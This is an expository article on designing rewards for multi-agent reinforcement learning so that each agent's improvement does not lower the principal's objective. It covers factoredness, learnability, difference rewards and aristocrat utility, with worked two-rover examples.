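# Designing agent rewards so that individual improvement never hurts the principal

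## What the principal wants and what each agent is paid for

A principal, which may be a person, an organisation or a public, sets several learning agents to work and cares only about their combined result. Its objective, G, is a function that scores the outcome of the whole system, but each agent i learns to increase its own agent reward, g_i. In reward design for multi-agent systems, the designer tries to choose these agent rewards so that whenever one agent increases its own, G does not fall.

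In a data network with a learning program at every router, the objective might be the total traffic delivered. For a group of vehicles exploring a planet, it might be the scientific value of the data they send home. Older papers call the objective the world utility or global reward, and the ag
ent rewards private utilities or payoff utilities.

A single program controlling every router or vehicle would avoid the problem, but this often isn't feasible. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, note that the parts may be unable to communicate freely, the central computer may be too weak to work out what everyone should do, or nobody may know which algorithm it should run. A single learner controlling ten vehicles that can each move in four directions would also have to choose among more than a million combined moves at every step, while ten separate learners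 would each choose among only four. Each separate learner then needs a reward, and the group's objective does not determine what that reward should be.

### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns from a numerical reward, without being shown the right action or needing to know why an action was rewarded. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the process as a loop. The agent chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps its current internal state to an action. The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

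When several agents act at once, the objective depends on the joint action, which is the list of all their actions. An agent's reward may therefore rise because of something another agent did. A common shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment and run an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that this is correct while the other agents keep their policies fixed, but not while they are all changing during training.

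A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It is the most common solution concept for games, according to *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). It is also a natural place for learning agents to stop changing their policies, but the outcome need not be good. In Braess's paradox, for example, a new road can lengthen every driver's journey even though each driver still picks their own fastest route.

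### Where the problem comes from

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer posed the design problem in this form at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1999, under the name "collective intelligence". *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (April 1999) defines such a system as one with many agents that each run reinforcement learning, little or no central communication or control, and a given function that rates the possible histories of the whole system.

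Economists, ecologists and game theorists mostly start with the rules that individuals follow and ask what the group will do. Wolpert and Tumer started with the result someone wants and asked which rewards would lead learners to produce it, assuming the learners are fairly good at obtaining whatever reward they have. They wanted an answer that needs no detailed model of the system, because a model of many learners running at once is hard to build and tends to fail when some detail is wrong.

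Wolpert, Tumer and Frank (1999), in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, ran an early test on two small simulated networks, where the objective was a low total delay for all traffic. A conventional router sends its traffic along whichever path looks quickest for that traffic, and ignores any bottleneck this creates for others. The alternative routers tried to reduce the extra delay that all traffic bound for the same destination added to the whole network. On the larger network under heavy load, when both kinds knew the recent load on every router, the average delay per packet was 6.94 with conventional routers and 6.35 with the alternative ones. A version with the new reward but only local observations averaged 6.82, still lower than the conventional routers with full load information.

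These were toy networks. The theory behind the reward also assumed that traffic for one destination does not directly affect how routers handle traffic for another, and the experimenters did little to ensure this. Still, the first two kinds of router had the same information and differed only in the quantity each was designed to reduce.

### How it differs from mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises auctions, taxes and similar rules. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* calls it perhaps the closest existing field to this problem, but explains over several pages why it does not fit.

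In mechanism design, the agents are normally people with their own preferences. A bidder at an auction has a private sense of what a painting is worth, and the auctioneer cannot change it. The auctioneer controls the rule that decides, from everyone's bids, who gets what and who pays how much, and that rule must usually treat all bidders alike. Because the preferences are private, much of the theory concerns how to get people to reveal them honestly.

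A designer of software agents has no such preferences to work around. Wolpert and Tumer write that "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal", so the designer doesn't need an auction to discover what the agents prefer. In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert contrast this with securities regulation. A ban on insider trading makes a harmful trade unattractive by adding the threat of prosecution, but the trader still wants wealth. A designer who writes an agent's whole reward can leave that desire out. Designers have less freedom when the agents are human. Wolpert and Tumer list road and air traffic among their applications, and note that the reward there has to respect people's existing, fairly inflexible preferences.

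The two fields also often have different aims. Mechanism design commonly seeks a Pareto-efficient outcome, one in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. An ordinary ascending auction may achieve this without earning the seller the highest possible revenue, because the winner might have been willing to pay more. Similarly, an outcome that is efficient with respect to the agents' preferences is of little use to a principal with a definite objective unless it also yields a high G.

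With this much freedom, a designer can give every agent G itself, in full, as its reward. Any agent that raises its own reward then raises the objective by exactly the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert accept that this team reward solves the design problem at equilibrium. In their view, mechanism design remains non-trivial only because its designers face restrictions that rule this solution out. They object to the team reward because real systems are not at equilibrium. Agents have to learn their way towards it, and the team reward may give them very little to learn from.

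The mathematics of mechanism design and reinforcement learning overlaps. Garrido-Merchán pairs the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves transfer, which charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others, with reinforcement learning's counterfactual baseline, which is subtracted from a reward to isolate one agent's contribution.

### The company analogy

The weakness of the team reward is easiest to see in a company. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* gives an example in which the objective is the firm's bottom line, the agents are its employees, and the agent rewards are their performance-based pay. A chief executive who wants employees to care about the bottom line can give them stock options, so that what is good for the company is also good for the employee.

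In practice, stock options work better in small companies than in large ones, which Wolpert and Tumer take as a prediction of their theory. In a firm of ten, someone who wins a big contract may well see the effect in the share price. In a firm of fifty thousand, the effect of the same contract is too small to distinguish from everything else that moved the price that day. The options still reward the right behaviour, but the employee can no longer use the share price to identify it. Learning agents on a team reward have the same difficulty, and it grows with every agent added. Wolpert and Tumer describe it as a problem of signal and noise, where the signal is the agent's own effect on its reward and the noise is the effect of all the other agents.

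The analogy is imperfect because an employee can reason about what helps the firm without looking at the share price, while a simple reinforcement learner can learn only from its reward.

### Two rovers and two sites

This section illustrates the choice of reward with a smaller version of a problem from *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005). In the original problem, thirty simulated rovers moved about a plane with fifteen sites worth 3 each and one site worth 10. If several rovers observed the same site, only the closest observation counted towards the objective.

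In the reduced version, two rovers each choose either site X, worth 10, or site Y, worth 3. A site counts only once, even if both rovers visit it. The joint action (X, Y) means that rover 1 goes to X and rover 2 goes to Y. The objective is 10 if both rovers go to X, 13 if they go to different sites, and 3 if both go to Y.

Agogino and Tumer compare three rewards, and each is easy to work out here for rover 1:

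- The team reward is G itself.
- The local reward is what G would be if rover 1 were alone, so it is 10 at X and 3 at Y regardless of rover 2.
- The difference reward is G minus what G would have been without rover 1.

| Joint action (rover 1, rover 2) | Objective G | G without rover 1 | Team reward | Local reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (X, X) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (X, Y) | 13 | 3 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
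| (Y, X) | 13 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| (Y, Y) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Under the local reward, each rover always earns a higher reward at site X than at site Y, so both learn to go to X. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves the principal with 10 when 13 was available. If the rovers are split up at (Y, X) and rover 1 switches to X, its local reward rises from 3 to 10 while the principal's objective falls from 13 to 10.

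Under the team reward, the same switch lowers rover 1's reward from 13 to 10, so rover 1 has no reason to make it. The equilibria are now (X, Y) and (Y, X), which are the two best outcomes. The difference reward has the same equilibria. At (X, X), rover 1 receives a reward of 0 because rover 2 would have observed the site anyway. Switching to Y raises that reward to 3. Whenever only rover 1 moves, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the objective.

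With only two rovers, the team reward and the difference reward work about equally well. The difference reward becomes more useful when there is a third rover far away, whose own sites bring in anything from 0 to 50 depending on where it goes. Rover 1's team reward at (Y, X) can then be anything from 13 to 63, which makes the 3 points that depend on its own choice hard to detect. Its difference reward at (Y, X) is still 3, because the distant rover's finds appear both in G and in the amount subtracted, and cancel. Rover 2's effect does not cancel, because it competes with rover 1 for the same sites, so rover 1's difference reward at X is 10 or 0 depending on where rover 2 goes.

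Tumer and colleagues found both kinds of failure in simulation. Ten agents had ten moves each per episode to collect tokens of different values on a grid of 100 squares. Agents rewarded only for the tokens they picked up themselves did worse than agents moving at random, because they all headed for the most valuable tokens. Agents given the team reward did better but learned slowly. Agents given difference rewards came close to the best possible total. With 100 agents on a larger grid, agents given the team reward fell further behind, as one would expect from the share-option example.

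These results favour the difference reward, but to compute it, a rover may need to know where all the others are, whereas the team reward can be computed once and broadcast to everybody. Agogino and Tumer therefore allow that any of the three rewards may be the best choice in a particular setting. To choose between them, a designer has to check whether actions that raise an agent's reward also raise the objective, and whether the agent can detect the effect of its own actions on its reward amid the effects of the other agents' actions.

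## Measuring whether a reward is factored and whether it can be learned

A designer can measure both properties before training any agents. Agogino and Tumer point out that the measurements depend only on the problem and the reward, not on the learning algorithm.

### The definition of factored

Let a be an action of agent i, and let b be everything the other agents do. The objective is then G(a, b) and the agent's reward is g_i(a, b). Under Wolpert and Tumer's definition, the reward is factored if, for every b and every pair of actions a and a′,

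sgn[g_i(a, b) − g_i(a′, b)] = sgn[G(a, b) − G(a′, b)]

where sgn is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. When the agent switches from one action to another and nobody else changes anything, its reward and the objective must both rise, both fall or both stay the same.

Because b is held fixed, the definition covers only changes by one agent. At (X, X), either rover would raise G from 10 to 13 by moving to Y alone, but if both move at once, G falls to 3. The definition also doesn't include other agents' rewards, so an agent may raise G and its own reward while sharply lowering another agent's.

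Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, explain that a more obvious condition is too weak. Under that condition, any change that raises every agent's reward must also raise G. The local reward in the rover example meets it, since the only change that raises both rovers' local rewards is the joint move from (Y, Y) to (X, X), which raises G from 3 to 10. Yet rovers that learn from the local reward settle at (X, X) and never reach a G of 13, because each rover looks only for changes that raise its own reward.

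Wolpert and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulation of 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the group when six agents came. When each night's visitors split its value equally, the agents' rewards added up to G, so anything that helped them all had to raise G. In a typical run the agents still spread evenly over the week, about 24 to a night, and G averaged 3.25. With a difference reward, 132 agents chose the same night and six chose each of the others, and G averaged 13.05.

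### Which rewards are factored

The definition leaves a designer with a large family of rewards to choose from. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, describes the whole family: a reward is factored exactly when, for each fixed b, it is a strictly increasing function of G. In symbols,

g_i(a, b) = Φ_b(G(a, b))

where Φ_b is strictly increasing over the values that G can take when the others do b.

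If the reward is a strictly increasing function of G for a given b, then a higher G means a higher reward and an equal G means an equal reward, so the signs match. To prove the converse, suppose the reward is factored and fix b. Any two actions that give the same G must give the same reward, so the reward is a function of G. Any action that gives a higher G must give a higher reward, so this function is strictly increasing. Wolpert and Tumer's earlier version of the theorem required the function to have a positive derivative, which is awkward when an agent has only a few separate actions, as the rovers do.

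The function can be different for each b. When rover 2 is at X, rover 1's difference reward is G − 10, and when rover 2 is at Y, it is G − 3. G is 13 at both (X, Y) and (Y, X), but rover 1 receives 10 at the first and 3 at the second. This does no harm, because rover 1 cannot turn one of these outcomes into the other by itself. The local reward is not in the family, because with rover 2 at X, it falls from 10 to 3 as G rises from 10 to 13.

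A designer can therefore subtract from G any quantity that depends only on the other agents, multiply the result by any positive number, or take its logarithm where it is positive. None of these operations changes how the agent ranks its actions.

Wolpert concludes that under factored rewards, the Nash equilibria are exactly the joint actions at which no single agent can raise G. If there are finitely many joint actions, the one with the highest G is an equilibrium, so at least one exists. There may also be equilibria with lower G, which can be improved only if several agents change their actions together.

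Learning agents spend much of their time away from any equilibrium, so a result that also applies there is useful. Wolpert and Tumer define an agent's intelligence as the share of its possible actions that would have done no better than the one it took, with the other agents fixed. An agent with an intelligence of 0.9 chose at least as well as 90% of its options. If the reward is factored, the agent's intelligence is the same whether one calculates it from the reward or from G. A half-trained agent that is doing fairly well by its own reward is therefore also doing fairly well for the principal, given what the others are doing.

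### Scoring partial agreement

Many useful rewards are not quite factored. For these, Agogino and Tumer calculate the degree of factoredness, which is the share of alternative actions for which the reward and the objective move in the same direction. At a joint action (a, b) with n sampled alternatives a′, it is

F = (1/n) Σ u[(g_i(a, b) − g_i(a′, b)) × (G(a, b) − G(a′, b))]

where u[x] is 1 if x is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. The product is positive when both changes have the same sign.

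At (X, X), rover 1's only alternative is Y, so the product for its local reward is (10 − 3) × (10 − 13) = −21, which scores 0. At (X, Y), the product is (10 − 3) × (13 − 3) = 70, which scores 1. The other two joint actions repeat these comparisons in reverse, so the local reward's average degree of factoredness is 1/2. For the difference reward, the products are (0 − 3) × (10 − 13) = 9 and (10 − 0) × (13 − 3) = 100, both positive, so its average is 1.

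The step function can miscount ties. Suppose each rover can also stay at its base and observe nothing. If both rovers are at X and rover 1 returns to base, G and the team reward both stay at 10. This is consistent with the definition of factored, but the product is 0, so the step function counts it as disagreement. Rover 1 has two alternatives at (X, X), so the team reward and the difference reward each score only 1/2 there. Agogino and Tumer write that the team reward always has a degree of 1, which is true only if no action leaves G unchanged. Treating every product of 0 as agreement would be worse, because a reward that never changed would then score 1. It is safest to compare the two signs directly, as the definition does.

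The score also depends on which situations the designer samples. The local reward favors the right choice for rover 1 only when rover 2 is at Y. If rover 2 spends half its time there, the local reward scores 1/2, but as both rovers learn to go to X, the score falls towards 0. Agogino and Tumer sampled from agents acting at random. They noted that sampling during learning could give different results, but found little difference in their rover problem.

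The score also doesn't measure the size of losses in G. A reward could agree with the objective on 99 changes out of 100 and cause a disaster on the last. In a footnote, Wolpert suggests several other measures, including 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's intelligence on its reward and its intelligence on G. This measure gives partial credit when the two intelligences are close, but because intelligence depends only on rankings, the measure still doesn't reflect the size of a loss. A designer worried about rare, large losses could also record the biggest fall in G among all the changes that raise the agent's reward. For the local reward in the two-rover example, this is 3 points.

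### Agents that maximise averages

A reward can be factored and still mislead an agent that has to act under uncertainty. Suppose a rover's reward is G squared, and it must choose between two routes. One is certain to make G equal to 5. The other makes G equal to 9 in good weather and 0 in bad weather, which are equally likely. A rover that maximizes its expected reward takes the second route, because the expected reward is 40.5 rather than 25, even though the expected G is 4.5 rather than 5.

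| | Good weather | Bad weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, safe route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| G, risky route | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| G squared, safe route | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| G squared, risky route | 81 | 0 | 40.5 |

Squaring is strictly increasing when G is never negative, so the reward is factored, with a degree of factoredness of 1, if the weather counts as part of b. By both measures, the risky route is better in good weather and the safe route is better in bad weather. But the rover doesn't know the weather in advance. Like most reinforcement learners, it chooses the action with the highest average reward, which is the risky route, and the principal's average drops from 5 to 4.5. Another agent that sometimes acts at random can have the same effect as the weather.

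Wolpert's theorem still holds here because it concerns only the order of outcomes. Wolpert says in another footnote that the theory does not use the usual axioms about expected utility. A learner that averages its rewards needs a stronger guarantee.

Rewards of the form G(a, b) − D(b) provide one. Here D can be any term that the agent cannot affect. Averaging over what the others might do gives

E[g_i | a] = E[G | a] − E[D]

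and E[D] is the same for every action, so it cancels when the agent compares two of them. The gap in average reward between two actions is then exactly the gap in average G. The team reward has this form with D equal to 0. The difference reward has it too, with D equal to what G would be without the agent. Multiplying the whole reward by a fixed positive number does no damage.

Multiplying a reward by a number that varies with b can lead an agent to a worse choice, even though the reward remains factored. Wolpert's general formula for difference rewards permits such a multiplier. Suppose it is 2 in good weather and 1 in bad. The risky route then gains 2 × 4 = 8 over the safe one in good weather and loses 5 in bad weather. Its average advantage is 1.5, so the rover again takes the worse route. A designer who rescales rewards should use the same factor under all conditions.

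The argument also assumes that the agent's action doesn't alter the probabilities of b. If rover 2 waits to see where rover 1 goes before choosing its own site, E[D] may depend on rover 1's action, in which case it no longer cancels. Unhackability, which becomes important when human welfare is the objective, is defined in terms of averages like these.

### Measuring learnability

Even a reward that ranks actions correctly on average is of little use to an agent that cannot detect the differences between them. Agogino and Tumer's measure of learnability compares the effect of the agent's own change with the effect of everyone else's:

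L = |g_i(a, b) − g_i(a′, b)| / |g_i(a, b) − g_i(a, b′)|

The top line is the change in the reward when only the agent switches from a to a′. The bottom line is the change when the agent keeps a and all the others switch from b to b′. These are the signal and the noise in the company example.

According to Wolpert and Tumer, noise causes problems after learning as well as during it. A trained agent still has to act without knowing exactly what the others will do, and the more its reward depends on them, the more often its choice turns out badly.

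For rover 1 at (X, X), with (Y, Y) as the alternative, the difference reward changes from 0 to 3 if rover 1 switches and from 0 to 10 if rover 2 does, so its learnability is 3/10, or 0.3. The team reward changes from 10 to 13 in both cases, so its learnability is 1. The team reward is therefore more learnable at this joint action, though one might expect the opposite from the usual argument for difference rewards.

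Adding a distant third rover that brings in 0 in the current joint action and 20 in the alternative changes the comparison. Rover 1's own effect on the team reward is still 3, but the effect of the others is |10 − 33| = 23, so the team reward's learnability falls to 3/23, or about 0.13. The difference reward's learnability stays at 0.3 because the third rover's yield cancels. The table extends the calculation to all four positions of the first two rovers. In each row, the alternative is for both of them to switch sites.

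| Joint action | Difference reward, with or without third rover | Team reward, two rovers | Team reward, three rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (X, X) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| (X, Y) | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.59 |
| (Y, X) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (Y, Y) | 3.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Average | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.34 |

With two rovers, the team and difference rewards are equally learnable on average, and which one is better depends on where the rovers are. With three, the difference reward is better in every row, and it would still be if the third rover's yield went from 20 to 0 instead.

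### When subtraction helps

Subtracting a term that the agent cannot affect never changes the signal, since the term is the same before and after the agent switches. It can make the noise larger or smaller.

At (X, X), rover 2's move to Y raises G by 3. It also lowers the counterfactual term by 7, because without rover 1 the group would earn 10 with rover 2 at X and only 3 with it at Y. Rover 1's difference reward therefore rises by 3 + 7 = 10. Subtracting the counterfactual term adds noise from rover 2, which competes with rover 1, but removes all the noise from the distant third rover. At (X, X), the difference reward becomes more learnable than G once the third rover's yield rises by more than 7 between its current action and the alternative.

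Wolpert and colleagues have a general version of this for objectives that vary smoothly. The learnability of the difference reward, divided by that of the team reward, equals

‖∇G‖ / ‖∇G − ∇G₀‖

where G₀ is the counterfactual term and ∇ measures how steeply a quantity changes with the other agents' behaviour. If the others affect G in nearly the same way with or without the agent, the two terms in the denominator almost cancel and the ratio is large. This is normally the case when the agent is a small part of a large system. It is less likely when a few agents depend closely on one another.

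The calculated ratio for the bar problem was about 11. In one version of the problem, agents with the team reward took five times as long to reach the best outcome as agents with the difference reward. In another version, they took more than thirty times as long. The ratio correctly predicted which reward would be faster, but did not reliably estimate how much faster.

Wolpert and Tumer present learnability as a guide for comparing rewards, not a full prediction of performance, which also depends on the learning algorithm and the number of possible actions. They add that a single value of the gradient-based measure has no meaning by itself because it changes with the units, so only comparisons between two rewards in the same situation are informative.

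Agogino and Tumer average the ratio over many alternatives, so a single alternative in which the other agents barely affect the reward can make the average enormous. An earlier formula by Wolpert and Tumer mostly avoids this by averaging the numerator and denominator separately before dividing.

A designer can also reduce the noise without changing the reward, by giving the agent more information. If rover 1 can see where rover 2 is going before choosing, the only noise left in the three-rover problem is the distant rover's yield. The team reward then has a learnability of 3/20, or 0.15, at (X, X), and the difference reward has no noise.

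### Many agents with separate effects

The advantage of subtraction is clearest when a large number of agents each add something to the objective independently. Let G be the sum of N contributions, each with variance σ². Under the team reward, an agent's own contribution has variance σ² and everybody else's contributions together have variance (N − 1)σ², so the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is

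σ² / ((N − 1)σ²) = 1/(N − 1)

This is 1 for two agents, 1/9 for ten and 1/99 for a hundred.

The ratio determines how long an agent needs to experiment. Suppose each of N agents picks at random between two actions, one of which adds a fixed amount more to G than the other. An agent that receives the team reward compares its average reward for the two. It must try each action about 2(N − 1) times for the gap between the averages to be twice its standard error. That is 18 times with ten agents and 198 with a hundred. Under a difference reward, the other agents' contributions cancel, so the agent needs to try each action only once. Share options in a big company are hard to learn from for the same reason as the team reward.

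Real learners face a harder problem because the other agents change their behaviour during the experiment. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert define learnability with a similar calculation. They divide the difference in expected reward between two of the agent's actions by the square root of the reward's average variance. If one reward has higher learnability than another for every pair of actions, and the designer scales it appropriately, it will give the agent higher expected intelligence.

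Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested the effect on a packing problem in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. Twenty agents each chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible without overfilling any. After 200 steps, agents given a team reward used 7.84 bins on average, while those given a difference reward used 3.52. Both rewards came from the same smoothed version of the objective and were factored with respect to it, so the gap is good evidence that being factored is not enough.

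### Opacity and how well an agent can do

Some papers invert the ratio. Wolpert and Tumer define opacity as a weighted average of the others' effect on the reward divided by the agent's own effect. For the single comparison at (X, X), the difference reward has an opacity of 10/3, and the team reward has an opacity of 1, or 23/3 with the third rover. The local reward has an opacity of 0.

The advantage of this form is that it leads to a bound on performance. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, state it as

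expected intelligence ≤ 1 − K, where K ≤ expected opacity

If the expected opacity is 0.1, then K is at most 0.1, and the upper limit on the agent's expected intelligence is at least 0.9. Low opacity allows the agent to do well but does not guarantee it, because a poor learning algorithm can fail even on a reward with zero opacity. When opacity is 1 or more, as it is for the team and difference rewards at (X, X), the inequality does not restrict K. Wolpert and Lawson nevertheless report that the bounds are usually tight in practice.

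The same papers use intelligence to show how the two properties work together. Let N_g be the list of all the agents' intelligences measured by their own rewards, and N_G the same list measured by the objective. The probability of reaching a particular value of G is then the sum, over all possible values of the two lists, of

P(G | N_G) × P(N_G | N_g) × P(N_g)

A learnable reward makes high values of N_g more likely. A factored reward makes N_G equal to N_g, so an agent that does well by its own reward does equally well for the principal. The remaining term, P(G | N_G), depends on whether the agents get stuck at a joint action that is far from the best but that no agent can improve on alone. This can happen even when the reward is both learnable and factored.

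### Why a reward cannot always have both properties

A reward is most learnable when it depends only on the agent's own action, so that g_i(a, b) = ψ(a). Wolpert and Tumer call such a reward perfectly learnable.

Now suppose that the agent's better choice depends on the others. There are then two actions, a and a′, and two patterns of behaviour by the others, b and b′, such that

G(a, b) > G(a′, b) and G(a, b′) < G(a′, b′)

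For the reward to be factored, the first inequality requires ψ(a) > ψ(a′), and the second requires ψ(a) < ψ(a′). These cannot both be true, so no perfectly learnable reward is factored in this situation.

If G ranks the agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do, the designer can fix b at any value and use G(a, b) as the agent's reward, which is then both factored and perfectly learnable. This is why the local reward would have worked in the case of many separate contributions. It fails for the two rovers because rover 1 should go to Y when rover 2 is at X, and to X when rover 2 is at Y. A reward that ignores rover 2 can rank rover 1's actions correctly in only one of these cases, so its average degree of factoredness over the four joint actions cannot exceed 1/2.

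Wolpert and Tumer give the example of an objective G equal to the product of two numbers, one chosen by the agent and the other by everyone else. Raising the agent's number raises G if the other number is positive and lowers G if it is negative, but a reward that ignores the others changes by the same amount in both cases.

For the two rovers, one can also work out how much noise a factored reward must contain. Write g(X, Y) for rover 1's reward when rover 1 is at X and rover 2 is at Y. Rearranging terms gives

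[g(X, Y) − g(X, X)] + [g(Y, X) − g(Y, Y)] = [g(X, Y) − g(Y, Y)] + [g(Y, X) − g(X, X)]

The brackets on the left contain the effects of rover 2's moves, and those on the right contain the effects of rover 1's. In a factored reward, both brackets on the right are positive. Rover 2's effects must therefore be at least as large in total as rover 1's, so the ratio of total signal to total noise cannot exceed 1 for any factored reward. The team reward and the difference reward both reach this limit, with signal and noise each totalling 13.

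A reward often can't be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable, so the designer has to decide which property to favour. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer consider only factored rewards and look for the one that minimises an expected inverse of learnability. In their 1999 introduction to the field, they also consider partly factored rewards, and recommend putting more weight on factoredness as the agents approach an equilibrium, so that they don't settle at the wrong one.

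In simulations with 50 agents, Wolpert and Lawson found that certain non-factored rewards with low opacity consistently did better than their factored counterparts. This suggests that giving up a little factoredness may serve the principal better if it makes the reward easier for agents to learn.

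## Building a difference reward and choosing what to subtract

A designer can make a factored reward more learnable by choosing carefully what to subtract from the objective. Building a difference reward takes four steps:

1. Write down G as a function of everyone's actions.
2. Pick a default action, a₀, for agent i.
3. Recompute G with a₀ in place of agent i's actual action, leaving everyone else's actions as they were.
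4. Subtract the second value from the first.

The result is

g_i(a, b) = G(a, b) − G(a₀, b)

For a rover, the obvious default is to stay at base, which gives the difference reward used for the two rovers so far.

The reward is factored because the subtracted term, D(b), cancels when the agent compares two actions:

g_i(a, b) − g_i(a′, b) = [G(a, b) − D(b)] − [G(a′, b) − D(b)] = G(a, b) − G(a′, b)

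This holds for any default action, and for any other D(b) that the agent's actions cannot change. Wolpert and colleagues call every reward of this form a difference utility. A designer can easily let the agent affect D(b) by accident, by computing it from the agent's own habits or by overlooking the later consequences of the agent's actions.

### Choosing the default

The simplest default is a null action, which amounts to removing the agent. Wolpert and Tumer named the resulting reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never been born. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) compares this reward to the Vickrey tolls and Groves mechanisms of economics and describes it as a generalisation of both, since the designer can use other defaults and apply it to whole sequences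 of actions.

The default need not be an action the agent could take. In the bar problem, where each agent picks one of seven nights, the designer can write an action as seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen night and 0 for the rest. Seven zeros mean staying at home, seven ones mean attending every night, and seven entries of 1/7 mean sending a seventh of an agent each night. No agent can choose any of these, but they are acceptable defaults as long as G has a value for them. Sometimes the designer has to extend G to provide one. If the default is half a rover at each site, for example, the designer could add the rule that half a rover collects half the value of any site that nobody else observes.

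The entries of 1/7 are an example of an average action, which is the second common default. A third option is to average the objective instead of the action. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the counterfactual term is

D(b) = Σ p(a) G(a, b)

The subtracted term is the expected value of G given what the other agents did. Wolpert and Tumer call the resulting reward the "aristocrat utility" because it measures how much better or worse the agent's actual action is than its average.

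Subtracting the value of G at the agent's average action often approximates the aristocrat utility well and is easier to compute. With the half-rover rule, both methods subtract the same amount for rover 1, which is 11.5 when rover 2 is at X and 8 when rover 2 is at Y. They differ when G is curved, as in the bar problem, because G at the average action is then not the same as the average of G over the actions.

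The table gives rover 1's reward under several choices. The aristocrat column assumes that rover 1 visits each site half the time. The last row gives the variance in rover 1's reward that comes from rover 2, averaged over rover 1's two actions. It assumes that rover 2 also visits each site half the time.

| Joint action | Team reward | Default: stay at base | Default: go to X | Default: go to Y | Aristocrat utility |
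|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (X, X) | 10 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| (X, Y) | 13 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| (Y, X) | 13 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (Y, Y) | 3 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Variance from rover 2 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 10.6 |

In every column, rover 1 earns 3 more at Y than at X when rover 2 is at X, and 10 more at X than at Y when rover 2 is at Y. The choice of default changes only how noisy the reward is, and a poor default, such as always going to X, makes it noisier than the team reward.

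### Why the aristocrat utility has the least noise

Wolpert and Tumer report that, under "usually benign approximations", the aristocrat utility has the lowest expected opacity of any difference reward. They don't give the full calculation, but a version that uses variance shows why the best term to subtract is an average.

Since subtraction leaves the agent's signal unchanged, the designer only has to minimise the noise. If the agent takes action a, the noise is the variance of G(a, b) − D(b) as b varies. Averaged over the agent's actions, it is

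Σ p(a) Var_b[G(a, b) − D(b)]

Let h(a, b) be the amount by which G(a, b) exceeds its average over b. Adding a constant to D makes no difference to the variance, so one can also assume that D averages zero. The noise is then the average over b of

Σ p(a) [h(a, b) − D(b)]²

For each b, the designer has to pick the one number, D(b), that best fits all the values h(a, b) by least squares. That number is their weighted mean, Σ p(a) h(a, b), which is the expected value of G minus a constant.

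This argument assumes that the agent's action is independent of what the others do and that variance is the right measure of noise. The second assumption matters for the two rovers because the absolute changes in rover 1's reward when rover 2 moves add up to 13 in every column of the table. The aristocrat utility has the smallest sum of squares because it divides this total evenly, with a change of 6.5 whichever site rover 1 is at. Variance is usually the more relevant measure for a learner that averages its past rewards, because it determines how many trials the learner needs.

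### The self-consistency problem

To calculate its aristocrat utility, an agent needs the current probabilities of its own actions. But once the agent starts learning from this reward, its behaviour changes and the probabilities it used are no longer correct.

Suppose rover 1 first chooses each site half the time and later chooses X 90% of the time. If the designer keeps updating the probabilities, the subtracted term falls from 11.5 to 10.3 when rover 2 is at X and rises from 8 to 12 when rover 2 is at Y. Rover 1's reward at (X, Y) therefore drops from 5 to 1, although the principal still gets 13. A learner that averages old and new rewards would mix values measured from different baselines.

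The problem is worse for an algorithm that compares whole policies. If the designer recomputes the baseline for each policy, the agent's average reward for any b is

Σ p(a) [G(a, b) − Σ p(a′) G(a′, b)] = 0

Every policy earns zero on average, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the best from the worst. The proof that difference rewards are factored doesn't apply here, because the subtracted term now depends on the agent's behavior. An algorithm that compares single actions against the same baseline avoids this problem because the gaps between actions still equal the gaps in G. A related failure can occur when the objective is human welfare and an agent shifts its own baseline by changing people.

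Tumer and Agogino mention that fixing the probabilities in advance avoids the problem. The designer might assume throughout that the agent takes each action equally often. The reward then stays factored however the agent behaves, because D(b) depends only on the others. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the reward is noisier than it could be, but it still ranks the agent's actions correctly. Using a fixed default action has the same advantage.

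### Actions with later consequences

So far, an agent's action has affected only G. In most real systems, it also affects what happens next, including what other agents do.

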